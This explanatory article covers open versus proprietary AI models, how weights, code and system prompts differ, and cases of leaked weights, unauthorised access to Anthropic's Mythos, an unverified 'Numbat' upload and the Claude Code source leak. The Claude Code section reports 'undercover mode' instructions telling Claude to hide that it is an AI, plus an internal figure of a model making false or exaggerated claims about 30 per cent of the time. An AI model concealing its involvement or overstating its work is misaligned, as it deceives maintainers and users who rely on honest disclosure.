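# Open and proprietary AI models, and the ethics of leaked weights and source code

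## What do releasing and leaking a model mean?

A large AI model is stored as a set of computer files. Developers make it by running text, images and other data through a training program, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers to improve the output. The final numbers are called the model's weights, and with a small amount of code they are enough to run it. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Occasionally, material that a company meant to keep secret leaks, and people dispute who may read, run or share it. Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from two loosely used words. "Model" may refer to any of several files, and developers apply "open" to very different sets of them.

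### What each file lets its holder do

The weights are the valuable part of a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, but copying the finished file costs next to nothing. Anyone who has the weights and the inference code (the program that loads the weights and uses them to compute an answer) can run the model in private, as often as their hardware allows. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further to change its behavior, which can undo the developer's safeguards. Rebuilding the model from scratch also requires the training code and the data, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Nobody can simply read the weights, because the file is a very long run of unlabeled numbers.

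Source code is the human-readable text of a program. An AI company's source code includes training code and product code. Training code contains the company's methods for building a model, so a rival who obtained it could save months of research, but would still need the data and a great deal of computing power to train a model. Product code runs the applications around the model, such as a chat app or a coding tool. Someone who has product code can study how the application works, look for security holes and build an imitation, but they do not have the model. The application still sends every request to the company's servers, and the company can refuse it.

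A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a developer puts before each conversation, telling the model what tone to take, which tools it may use and what to decline. Someone who obtains a system prompt can read the instructions and paste them into another model. That model will follow them, but its abilities will stay the same.

Training data is what the model learned from. Anyone who has it can search it for private information or copyrighted books, and can train a new model on it. Storage is seldom an obstacle. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the Pile, a well-known training set, at 1,346 GB and describes it as fairly easy to host. But the data can't be run as a model, and even training on it with the original code would produce a similar model, not an identical one, because developers themselves have trouble repeating a training run exactly.

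### From internal use to open source

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides model release into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API lets other people's programs send requests to the model.) Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale and give example models, placing Google's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, at the closed end.

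Developers usually sell access to commercial models online. Customers use an app or connect their software to an API, and the weights never leave the developer's machines. Even customers whom OpenAI allowed to fine-tune GPT-5 did so on OpenAI's systems and did not receive the weights. The policy researcher Toby Shevlane calls this general approach structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its advantages for developers, who can enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access.

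Vetted access limits a model to people the developer has approved, such as outside auditors before a launch. Some developers widen access in stages and watch for problems as they go. Approved people may receive a login, which the developer can cancel, or a copy of the weights, which any of them could leak.

Anyone may download open weights without approval. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, openly released the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model, in July 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company did the same with the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November.

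People often call such models "open source", and most of them are not. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer has to supply whatever a person would need in order to modify the system properly:

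- the weights and other parameters, on terms that guarantee those freedoms;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Kimi K3 falls short of this in two ways. Moonshot AI's licence covers weights, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation, but not training data. The licence also restricts use. A business that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue of more than $20 million in any twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3" on screen. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the licence for the previous generation, K2, had only the display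 rule, and gave Moonshot credit for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source". Meta has been less careful with the term. Its Llama models come with only inference code and a restrictive licence, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source either.

Some critics find the definition too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objects that it permits secret training data. He argues that a neural network's data *is* its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. The initiative answers in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of replies to common questions, that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. It adds that the law often forbids sharing data that was legal to train on, especially medical records, and that requiring all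 of the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Weights, code and a good description of the data are enough to adapt a model, but checking whether a particular person's records or a particular book went into it requires the data itself, so Schneier's objection stands for that purpose.

Even the initiative's standard is hard to meet. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, would probably have passed with different licence terms. Its weights, code and data were all available, but with limits on their use. Because of cases like this, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, grade each component separately instead of using a single scale from closed to open. A model may have open weights but closed data, or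 full documentation but no downloads.

A restriction in a licence is also much weaker than one on a server. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Meta could object, but it could not stop them by closing an account.

### Release, leak, theft and misuse

Everything so far concerns what developers choose to publish, but files also spread without their consent. News reports tend to use "leaked", "stolen" and "hacked" interchangeably, so the table separates five events by what happens to the files.

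| Event | What happens | Who has a copy afterwards | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Someone entitled to publish puts the files online, usually under a licence | Anyone who wants one | Enforce the licence |
| Accidental leak | The owner exposes files by mistake, for instance by packing them into a public download | Whoever noticed in time, and whoever they shared with | Take down the original; send takedown notices (formal demands that a website remove copied material) |
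| Deliberate leak | A person makes the files public against the owner's wishes | Potentially anyone | The same, and pursue the leaker |
| Exfiltration kept private | Someone copies the files out of the owner's systems and tells nobody | The taker, and perhaps a government or rival behind them | Nothing, until the owner discovers the loss |
| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Someone gets at the online service without permission, for instance with another customer's login | Nobody outside the company | Close the account |

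One event can turn into another. A spy's private copy becomes a deliberate leak when the spy posts it. Unauthorised use can also come close to copying, because a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them (distillation) and reproduce some of the original's abilities without access to its weights.

These distinctions matter for judging both harm and blame. In an accidental leak, nobody has broken in, and the first people to open the files may not know they are confidential. When a model leaks to everyone, researchers and small firms can at least study it, whereas private exfiltration benefits only the party that obtains the model. Outsiders also know least about private exfiltration. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a competent thief would try to keep the theft from becoming public.

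Before releasing weights, a developer can test how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, remove dangerous material from the training data, or decide not to publish. A leak or theft can happen without any of these steps. A developer that planned to keep its weights private may have relied instead on filters and monitoring that run on its own servers, which don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as open ones, potentially with none of the mitigations.

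### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that hosts its own model can repair it for every user at once, or switch it off. Publishing the weights quickly ends that control. On 27 July 2026, the day Kimi K3's weights appeared, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. To withdraw the model that evening, Moonshot would have needed the cooperation of the companies running their own copies and of every person who had downloaded one.

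Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, can delete files. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy on someone else's server or hard drive. If researchers find a flaw in a published model, the developer can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and products built on the old version keep the flaw.

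Users who run their own copy of a model can count on having the same model next year, whatever its developer decides.

Copies of a model's weights remain usable whether or not the owner agreed to publish them. A court can forbid people to use a leaked file and a website can take it down, but neither step deletes the copies people have already made. Leaked source code is just as hard to recall, though it becomes outdated as the company rewrites its product. Leaked weights run just as well years later, and lose value only as better models become available to the same people.

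### Size, and who can run a copy

Having the file and being able to use it are different things. Solaiman and colleagues draw this line between *release*, which makes a component available, and *access*, which also takes hardware, money and skill. For weights the hardware requirement follows largely from one multiplication. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

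size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers commonly train models at 16 bits per parameter (here, per weight). Engineers can then round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, a step called quantisation, which shrinks the file but lowers quality somewhat. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits (7 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.5 billion bytes). Solaiman and colleagues give a rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20 per cent more memory than the weights alone, so the 4-bit version needs a little over 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop.

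Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as a 7-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 TB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model, lists a 4-bit format for the weights, which reduces the total to 1.4 TB (2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8). The actual download is larger, 1.56 TB by Willison's count, probably because the format stores a scaling factor with every small block of weights and some layers stay at higher precision.

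A file of that size fits on a cheap 2 TB drive, but running the model is harder because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips (GPUs). Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. This reduces calculation but saves hardly any memory, since the next token may use different ones. Adding a fifth to 1.56 TB brings the requirement to nearly 1.9 TB. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips has about 2.1 TB, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, confirms that K3 "can barely fit" on one. The model needs at least 16 of the previous chip, the B200.

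Almost no household could afford such a server. The British retailer Scan lists one at £540,000, and the American supplier Exxact quotes $413,237 for a similar machine that draws about 15 kilowatts, as much as five electric kettles. Renting costs less at first. The cloud company Runpod puts the cost at about $72 an hour, or $1,700 a day, so eight months of continuous use would cost as much as buying the Exxact machine.

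Who can use a leaked model therefore depends heavily on who owns the hardware. If a 7-billion-parameter model leaks, anyone with a laptop can run it, and the model's owner has no practical way of finding them. If a model the size of Kimi K3 leaks, only governments, large companies, cloud providers and a few well-funded laboratories can run it at will. Everyone else has to rent hardware. A criminal group could easily afford to do that for a week, but renting means putting the stolen file on the machines of a company that can cancel the contract.

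A lawful release would reach far more people than a leak of the same file, because hosts can openly run the model for customers who don't own the hardware. Most of the providers Willison found charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. Reputable hosts are unlikely to offer a leaked model in this way.

The hardware barrier can also fall after a model is released or leaked, because someone with enough chips can use a large model to train a small one. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did this openly with its R1 model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that the version with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. Someone holding a leaked large model could do the same and share the smaller model, which would lack some of the original's ability but would not need a server.

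## Which model weights have leaked, and what followed?

Most of the evidence on what happens when weights leave their owner's control comes from four models: NovelAI's image generator, Meta's LLaMA, a Mistral model that circulated as Miqu, and Microsoft's WizardLM-2, which its makers published and then tried to withdraw. All four cases date from 2022 to 2024, and hobbyists could run at least the smaller versions at home. By contrast, in the best-known incidents of 2026, strangers used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without ever holding its weights, and an anonymous uploader offered files that may have nothing to do with Anthropic.

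### NovelAI (October 2022)

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories, added an image generator in early October 2022. Its engineers had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI had published that August, on anime-style illustrations. On 6 October an intruder got into NovelAI's private code repositories, and the image models' weights and much of the company's source code soon appeared on file-sharing networks. NovelAI announced the breach the next day and said it was investigating, but by then people were passing the files directly to one another.

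Most of them already had a program that could run the model. A developer who goes by AUTOMATIC1111 maintained the most popular free interface for Stable Diffusion, and within about a day he added support for NovelAI's format of hypernetwork, a small add-on network that shifts a model's style. Stability AI banned him from its Discord server, and critics accused him of copying leaked code. He denied it and said NovelAI's own code contained lines from his project, which at the time had no licence permitting anyone to copy it.

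The quarrel mixed up two complaints, that he had copied code and that he had made the leaked files easier to use. Anyone could check the first by comparing the two programs line by line. The second could be true even if he had written every line himself, since a program can open a file without containing any part of it.

Hobbyists then built on the weights. Besides fine-tuning them, they merged them with other Stable Diffusion models by averaging, weight by weight:

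merged weight = α × (weight in model A) + (1 − α) × (weight in model B),

where α sets how much of each parent goes into the mix. This works when both models descend from the same original. It costs almost nothing and needs no training data, and many popular anime models of the following year had NovelAI's weights somewhere in their ancestry. After several rounds of mixing, often without records, nobody could say how much of a given model came from the leak.

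The same mixing makes the harm hard to assess. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, reported that offenders were producing such images with openly available generators that run on a home computer. NovelAI's model was this kind of tool, but so was Stable Diffusion, which anyone could lawfully download and fine-tune. NovelAI lost exclusive control of one model, but it stayed in business and later sold access to better ones.

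### LLaMA (March 2023)

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Meta offered the weights for non-commercial use to academics, government bodies and other researchers, and considered applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing download of all four models on a message board. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights total roughly 235 GB, which a home internet connection can download in a day or two.

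Meta responded mildly in public, acknowledging that some people had tried to get around the approval process and saying it would keep sharing the models with researchers. Its lawyers, however, sent copyright takedown notices to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. One notice to GitHub concerned a short script that downloaded the files, so Meta was pursuing tools that pointed to the weights as well as copies of them. The notices got the most visible pages removed but had no effect on file-sharing networks, where anyone who downloads the files can also share them.

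Use of LLaMA spread quickly. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran it on an ordinary laptop by rounding its weights to 4 bits. Within days a user had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, at around ten seconds per token. Gerganov did not supply any weights, and most hobbyists had no lawful source for them.

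Universities had one, because Meta had approved many of them. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the 7-billion model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, and named the result Alpaca. It cost them under $600 and behaved much like a commercial chatbot in simple exchanges, although they closed its public demonstration within days because of the hosting cost and its false or harmful answers. A team from Berkeley and other universities followed with Vicuna, fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Since Meta's licence did not let them pass on its weights, they published only the differences:

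published file = Vicuna's weights − LLaMA's weights.

Anyone who had LLaMA's weights, whether as an approved researcher or from the leak, could recover Vicuna by adding the published differences between the two models' weights.

In May a Google engineer argued in a leaked internal memo that outsiders working on LLaMA were solving in weeks problems that Google still considered open. The engineer also called Meta the one clear winner, because so many people were now improving software for its design. This was one employee's opinion, written to persuade colleagues, but the point about software held up. llama.cpp became one of the standard ways to run open-weight models from any developer.

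In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed those risks before releasing LLaMA. They argued that Meta had made a leak likely by giving the weights to many applicants with few protections, and that it should have planned for one. They also noted that LLaMA would write a message in which a son asks for money, a common opening for fraud, while ChatGPT refused.

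Some people did misuse LLaMA. The *Washington Post* reported that June that people were using it to build sexually explicit chatbots. There was little evidence of the more serious harms the senators had listed. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals that summer, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an older model that anyone could legally download, rather than LLaMA.

On 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the leak, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with permission for most commercial use. Nobody can reliably separate the leak's effects after that date from those of Meta's own releases, because the newer models were better and lawful, ran on the same software, and had nearly the same name. For example, Chinese researchers built a military chatbot on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, a size that exists in both the leaked and the published generation. Later cases appear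 to involve the published models. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in 2025 that a Russian propaganda network was writing fake news articles with altered versions of Llama 3, which Meta had released openly.

The benefits are also hard to attribute to the leak. Stanford's work did not depend on it. Gerganov had already written a similar program for a speech-recognition model, so he might well have written one for the next good language model that Meta or anyone else published. The leak probably brought the hobbyist software forward by some months and gave it far more early users.

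### Miqu (January 2024)

In late January 2024 an unknown user posted a 70-billion-parameter language model called "miqu-1-70b", with no explanation of its origin. People who tried it found that it used Mistral's prompt format and gave answers much like those of Mistral Medium, a model that the French company Mistral AI was selling only through its online service. Some suspected a leak, and others thought someone had trained an imitation on Mistral's answers.

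Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had given to a few companies. Mistral had made it by training Meta's Llama 2 further, so that it would have something to offer quickly. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise the file and possibly tell which customer received it. Mensch commented on the upload to suggest that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand its removal.

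Only rounded versions of the model had leaked, the most precise at about 5 bits per weight. Users expanded these to 16 bits so that standard tools could fine-tune them, but this couldn't restore the lost detail. The results were still good enough for hobbyists to merge and fine-tune, and several of their versions became popular for writing fiction. The leak does not seem to have hurt Mistral much. In February, the company launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, along with a partnership with Microsoft. It had already said that it had moved on from the leaked model, which may explain why Mensch was willing to joke.

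The leak came through a business partner who had received the weights lawfully. Meta had lost control of LLaMA in much the same way, after sending copies to many approved people.

### WizardLM-2 (April 2024)

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team announced three language models called WizardLM-2 and published the weights of the smallest and largest under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them. The files were gone by the next day. The team apologised and explained that it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before any release. It promised to put the models back once the test was done, but never did.

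The news site 404 Media reported at the time that people had already downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them. Commercial hosts kept offering the large model to paying customers because the licence appeared to allow it.

Microsoft published no test result, so outsiders never learned whether the model would have failed. The missing test may also have mattered less because the large model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had published days earlier. Anybody who wanted a capable model without Microsoft's safety checks could have used that.

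Meta had another leak in July 2024, when a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, appeared on file-sharing networks a day before the official release. After the release, anyone could lawfully download the model and do whatever the leaked copy had made possible.

### Mythos (April 2026): access without the weights

The incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 concerned access and source code. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding security holes in software. It gave around 40 large companies access so that they could repair their own products first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla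 had used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The members met in a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed the model's online address from the pattern of earlier addresses. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the basic claim hard to doubt.

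An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (also quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*). Anthropic added that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. According to Bloomberg, the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

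This was unauthorised use of a hosted model, though headlines called it a leak. The weights stayed on the servers that ran the model, so the group had no copy to share or alter, and it would lose access once someone closed the route it used.

The owner can cut off an intruder only after noticing them, and this group had about two weeks of access. If a model finds security holes, its answers alone may be enough to do damage, because a working description of an unrepaired flaw stays useful after the intruder loses access. As far as anyone knows, this group showed restraint, but that is little indication of how the next intruders would behave.

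David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The Miqu and LLaMA leaks also began among people the developer had approved or their associates. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had.

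### Numbat (November 2026), and how to test a supposed leak

In November 2026 an anonymous uploader posted what purported to be an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model. According to the uploader's description, *numbat*, the model had about 14 trillion parameters, five times as many as Kimi K3, and was saved roughly 93 per cent of the way through its main training run. The complete set would fill 772 files and 7.72 TB. The uploader listed the first file, said the rest would follow, and refused to explain how they had obtained any of it. The upload had nearly 6,000 downloads in a month, although no commercial host offered the model.

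People challenged the claim at once, and the uploader's evidence for it is weak. The first piece of evidence was the name "Numbat", which does appear in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as the codename of an unreleased model. But that code had leaked in March, so by November anyone could have found the name in it. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code and no model weights.

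The uploader also argued that the design matched what people would expect of Anthropic's next model, but a forger would aim for exactly that. The remaining arguments were that the file sizes agreed with the index and that the numbers in each file decoded correctly.

The sizes do add up. Numbat's weights are supposedly in NVFP4, a format that gives each weight 4 bits and each group of 16 weights a shared 8-bit scaling factor. That makes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight, and

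7.72 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 13.7 trillion weights,

which is close enough to "about 14 trillion". The same sum would work for a file of random numbers. Any numbers at all will decode correctly once somebody has saved them properly in the format.

The experiment *leviathan-19t* is a 19-trillion-parameter "model that contains nothing". Its maker built it to show that Hugging Face calculates a model's size from the headers of its files, which are short labels that describe the data, without reading the data itself. A huge parameter count on a download page therefore does not prove that anyone trained anything.

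The uploader also says that Anthropic used NVFP4, an NVIDIA format, to evaluate the model on Trainium2, which is odd because Trainium2 is an Amazon chip with no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic. Storing the weights in that format would still save memory, so the story could be true. The training log and evaluation scores that came with the files don't prove it, since anyone could have typed them.

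The best test is to compare the files with a genuine copy. When LLaMA leaked, a researcher who had received the weights from Meta compared them with the leaked files and reported that they matched. The owner can always make this comparison, which is why Mensch's statement ended the argument over Miqu. But an owner can also decline to comment, and outsiders can learn nothing from its silence, because a company might ignore either a crude forgery or a damaging leak.

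Outsiders without a genuine copy can compare behavior if the real model is available online. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜*, describes a simple version by Tomáš Bruckner, a researcher in Prague, who asked 165 models for a random number between 1 and 100, thirty times each. Their answers were far from random. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, GPT-4o often answered 42, 37 or 57, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, which would have a probability of one in 10⁶⁰ if every number were equally likely. Because two models can have the same most common answer, Bruckner added other tasks, such as naming a color, an animal or a city, and combined the results into a fingerprint.

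He designed the method to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Researchers at the German institute CISPA had earlier audited 17 such services and found several suspected swaps, including a supposed GPT-5 that looked more like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic has since developed its own check, which takes 17 seconds, according to 新智元's *Anthropic亲手终结「套壳AI」！17秒扒下假模型头套，验身速度快5000倍* (2026). Anyone selling access to a "leaked" model could be running the same swindle, and buyers could test for it the same way.

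Fingerprints would have worked well on Miqu, because it could be compared with Mistral Medium, which was commercially available. They are of little use for Numbat, because nobody outside Anthropic has a confirmed version to query. The uploader also says that the files predate the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If so, even a genuine copy would not answer like Claude.

A model at that stage should still be very good at predicting text. Testers can check this with articles written after the files appeared, which the model cannot have memorised, by measuring the probability it gives to each actual next token. The usual score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability, and lower is better. To compare models that divide text into different tokens, testers divide the total −log *p* for each article by its length in bytes. Random numbers in place of real weights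 would score very badly. A forger could pass off a disguised open-weight model, but it would score no better than the original, and comparing the weights might reveal the source. If the files clearly beat every public model, then someone's valuable private model had leaked, although the score alone would not identify the owner.

This test needs all 772 files and about 9.3 TB of memory, assuming that Numbat needs a fifth more memory than its weights take up. That would require five eight-chip B300 servers, each of which can barely hold Kimi K3. At $72 an hour each, the servers would cost $360 an hour, which a university or a newspaper could afford for an afternoon.

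Another check takes less computing power and needs only one file. Training leaves patterns in weights that random numbers lack. For example, words with related meanings end up with similar lists of numbers in the table that holds a list for each token. The first file often includes this table, and if this one does, anyone with a decent computer could look for those patterns. Finding them would show that the numbers came from some trained model, and the tester would then have to rule out the public ones. The uploader offered no result of this kind, and the only link to Anthropic in the description is a codename that was already public. Numbat should count as an unverified claim, not a leak of Anthropic's weights.

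### How far owners contained the copies, and which harms followed

No owner in these cases recovered weights that had been copied. Meta tried hardest, sending takedown notices, while Mistral made little effort, but anyone determined to find either model still could. Microsoft removed its own files within about a day, but others had already copied them. Only Anthropic could still end the outsiders' use, because they had never held a copy.

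Because of Meta's legal position, businesses that wanted a model like LLaMA in the spring of 2023 could not safely build products on the leaked one, and several groups spent money on lawful substitutes. Together, an American AI company, led the RedPajama project, which rebuilt a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens from Meta's published description. Researchers at Berkeley used it to train a replacement model, OpenLLaMA. Hobbyists mostly ignored the licence. A takedown campaign can keep a leaked model out of openly sold products even when it cannot stop private use.

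The leaked files lost importance more because they became outdated than because of legal action. By the end of 2023, few people had a reason to prefer the original LLaMA to its lawfully released successors, and the same was soon true of Miqu.

The documented harm from LLaMA is much less than the senators feared, but the public record is a poor measure of actual harm. Developers have no log of what people do with a model at home, and victims of fraudulent messages seldom learn which program wrote them. Investigators identified the Llama 3 propaganda network partly because its operators made mistakes. More careful users of the original LLaMA could have gone unnoticed, so the lack of documented cases is only moderate evidence that misuse was rare.

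These cases are even weaker evidence about future leaks, because none of the leaked models was the best available at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than LLaMA, less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak. Mensch described Miqu as an old model, and WizardLM-2 was a modest improvement on a model that was already public. Unlike any leak so far, a leak of Mythos's weights would have given private parties a model that its developer considered too dangerous to sell.

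## What came of the Claude Code source leak?

Three weeks before news broke that outsiders were using Mythos, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which lets a Claude model read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. On 31 March 2026, people discovered that they could get the original source code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files, from version 2.1.88. No model weights leaked, and Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data or credentials did either.

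Programmers call this kind of software a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines it as everything in an AI agent except the model: the loop that sends requests to the model and acts on its answers, the tools it may use, its memory, and the rules for when it must ask permission.

### A packaging mistake

Anthropic's engineers write Claude Code in the programming language TypeScript. Before each release, a program called a bundler packs the source files into a compact form that runs well but is very hard to read. A source map is a debugging file that links each part of the compact program to the original line of code, so that engineers can trace a crash back to what they wrote. It often contains the original code or points to it, so companies that keep their code secret normally keep their source maps secret too.

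This time the 59.8 MB source map went out with a routine update on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and announced it on X, and within hours developers had copied the code to GitHub.

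Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, said that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, its safeguards failed to catch a very large file that should not have been in the release. The programmer AkitaOnRails estimated in a blog post, *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), that a script of about five lines could have blocked the release.

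Anthropic had made much the same mistake before. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* attributes that exposure to a nearly identical source-map error. Anthropic's takedown notices from the following month support this account. One notice published by GitHub (2025) targets a coding assistant whose maker said they had built it from TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package.

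### What readers found

Much of the early excitement was about unreleased features. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the code contained dozens of switched-off capabilities that looked finished. One, called Kairos, would keep Claude working in the background, deciding at regular intervals whether to act. It would postpone any action likely to hold up the user for more than 15 seconds. A related process, autoDream, would merge duplicate notes in the tool's memory between sessions and delete facts that later work had contradicted. These plans interested competitors and customers, but the public had no pressing need to know them early.

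Readers also found a defence against distillation. Claude Code could have Anthropic's servers add fake tools to the model's instructions. If a rival recorded this traffic and trained a model on it, that model might learn to call tools that don't exist. Publishing the trick helped anyone who wanted to filter out the fake tools, but did little for ordinary users.

The finding with the strongest claim to public interest was "undercover mode", which applied when Anthropic's employees used Claude Code in public or open-source projects. They could not turn it off. The instructions told Claude to keep internal codenames and unreleased version numbers out of its descriptions of code changes. They also prohibited "any mention that you are an AI" and the line that normally credits Claude as a co-author.

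*Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the mode let Anthropic test unannounced models and work with undisclosed partners without revealing them. This is the article's guess, not Anthropic's explanation, and it accounts well for the ban on codenames but less well for the ban on mentioning AI, since nobody would be surprised that Anthropic's engineers use Claude.

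Maintainers of open-source projects have good reason to want to know whether AI helped write a contribution. Some review AI-written code differently, and a few projects, such as Gentoo Linux, refuse it. Anthropic's employees could still have disclosed the AI's help themselves, and the leaked instructions don't show how often they didn't. But the instructions do show that Anthropic had set the tool to conceal this help by default for its own staff.

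Some readers of the leaked code found an internal measurement of a model's honesty. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara made false or exaggerated claims around 30 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent in an earlier version. Capybara was also an internal name for Mythos, which Anthropic was then preparing to announce. The increase matters to future customers, but the figure describes a model still in development and is hard to interpret without the test questions. It can't be compared with another company's error rate, or even with that of the finished Mythos.

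Other discoveries were immediately useful to paying users. AkitaOnRails relays a finding that Claude Code read only the first 2,000 lines of a long file, without warning the user that it had stopped. Users could now tell it to read such files in sections. A comment in the code also recorded that repeated failures in one feature had wasted about 250,000 requests a day worldwide until engineers limited retries.

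### Why people can read code but must test weights

Readers made these discoveries within hours because source code is text. Someone who wonders whether Claude Code hides its involvement can search for the relevant instruction and see which conditions switch it on. Programmers also leave comments explaining what they did and why. Once one reader has described a passage accurately, other people can learn from the description without having the file.

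If Anthropic had instead trained a model to conceal its involvement in writing code, the weights would contain no readable instruction to do so. A tester would have to run the model on suitable hardware, give it many programming tasks in public and private projects, and count how often it failed to mention its involvement. The resulting rate would apply only to those tasks, and if the model concealed its involvement only in some rare situation, the tester might never see it.

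Reading code has limits too. The undercover instructions show what Anthropic told Claude to do, but only tests could show how reliably Claude followed them. The code on Anthropic's servers did not leak, so readers could see that Claude Code could request fake tools, but not how often the servers sent them. Features that were switched off in the code may never reach customers.

Readers also cannot reliably tell who wrote the code. Claude reportedly wrote around 90 per cent of Claude Code, and some commentators treated the leak as a look at what AI-written software is like. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, uses the leaked code as an example of how large such a product can get, but warns that there is no public, audited measure of how much of it an AI wrote.

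### How one takedown notice disabled 8,100 repositories

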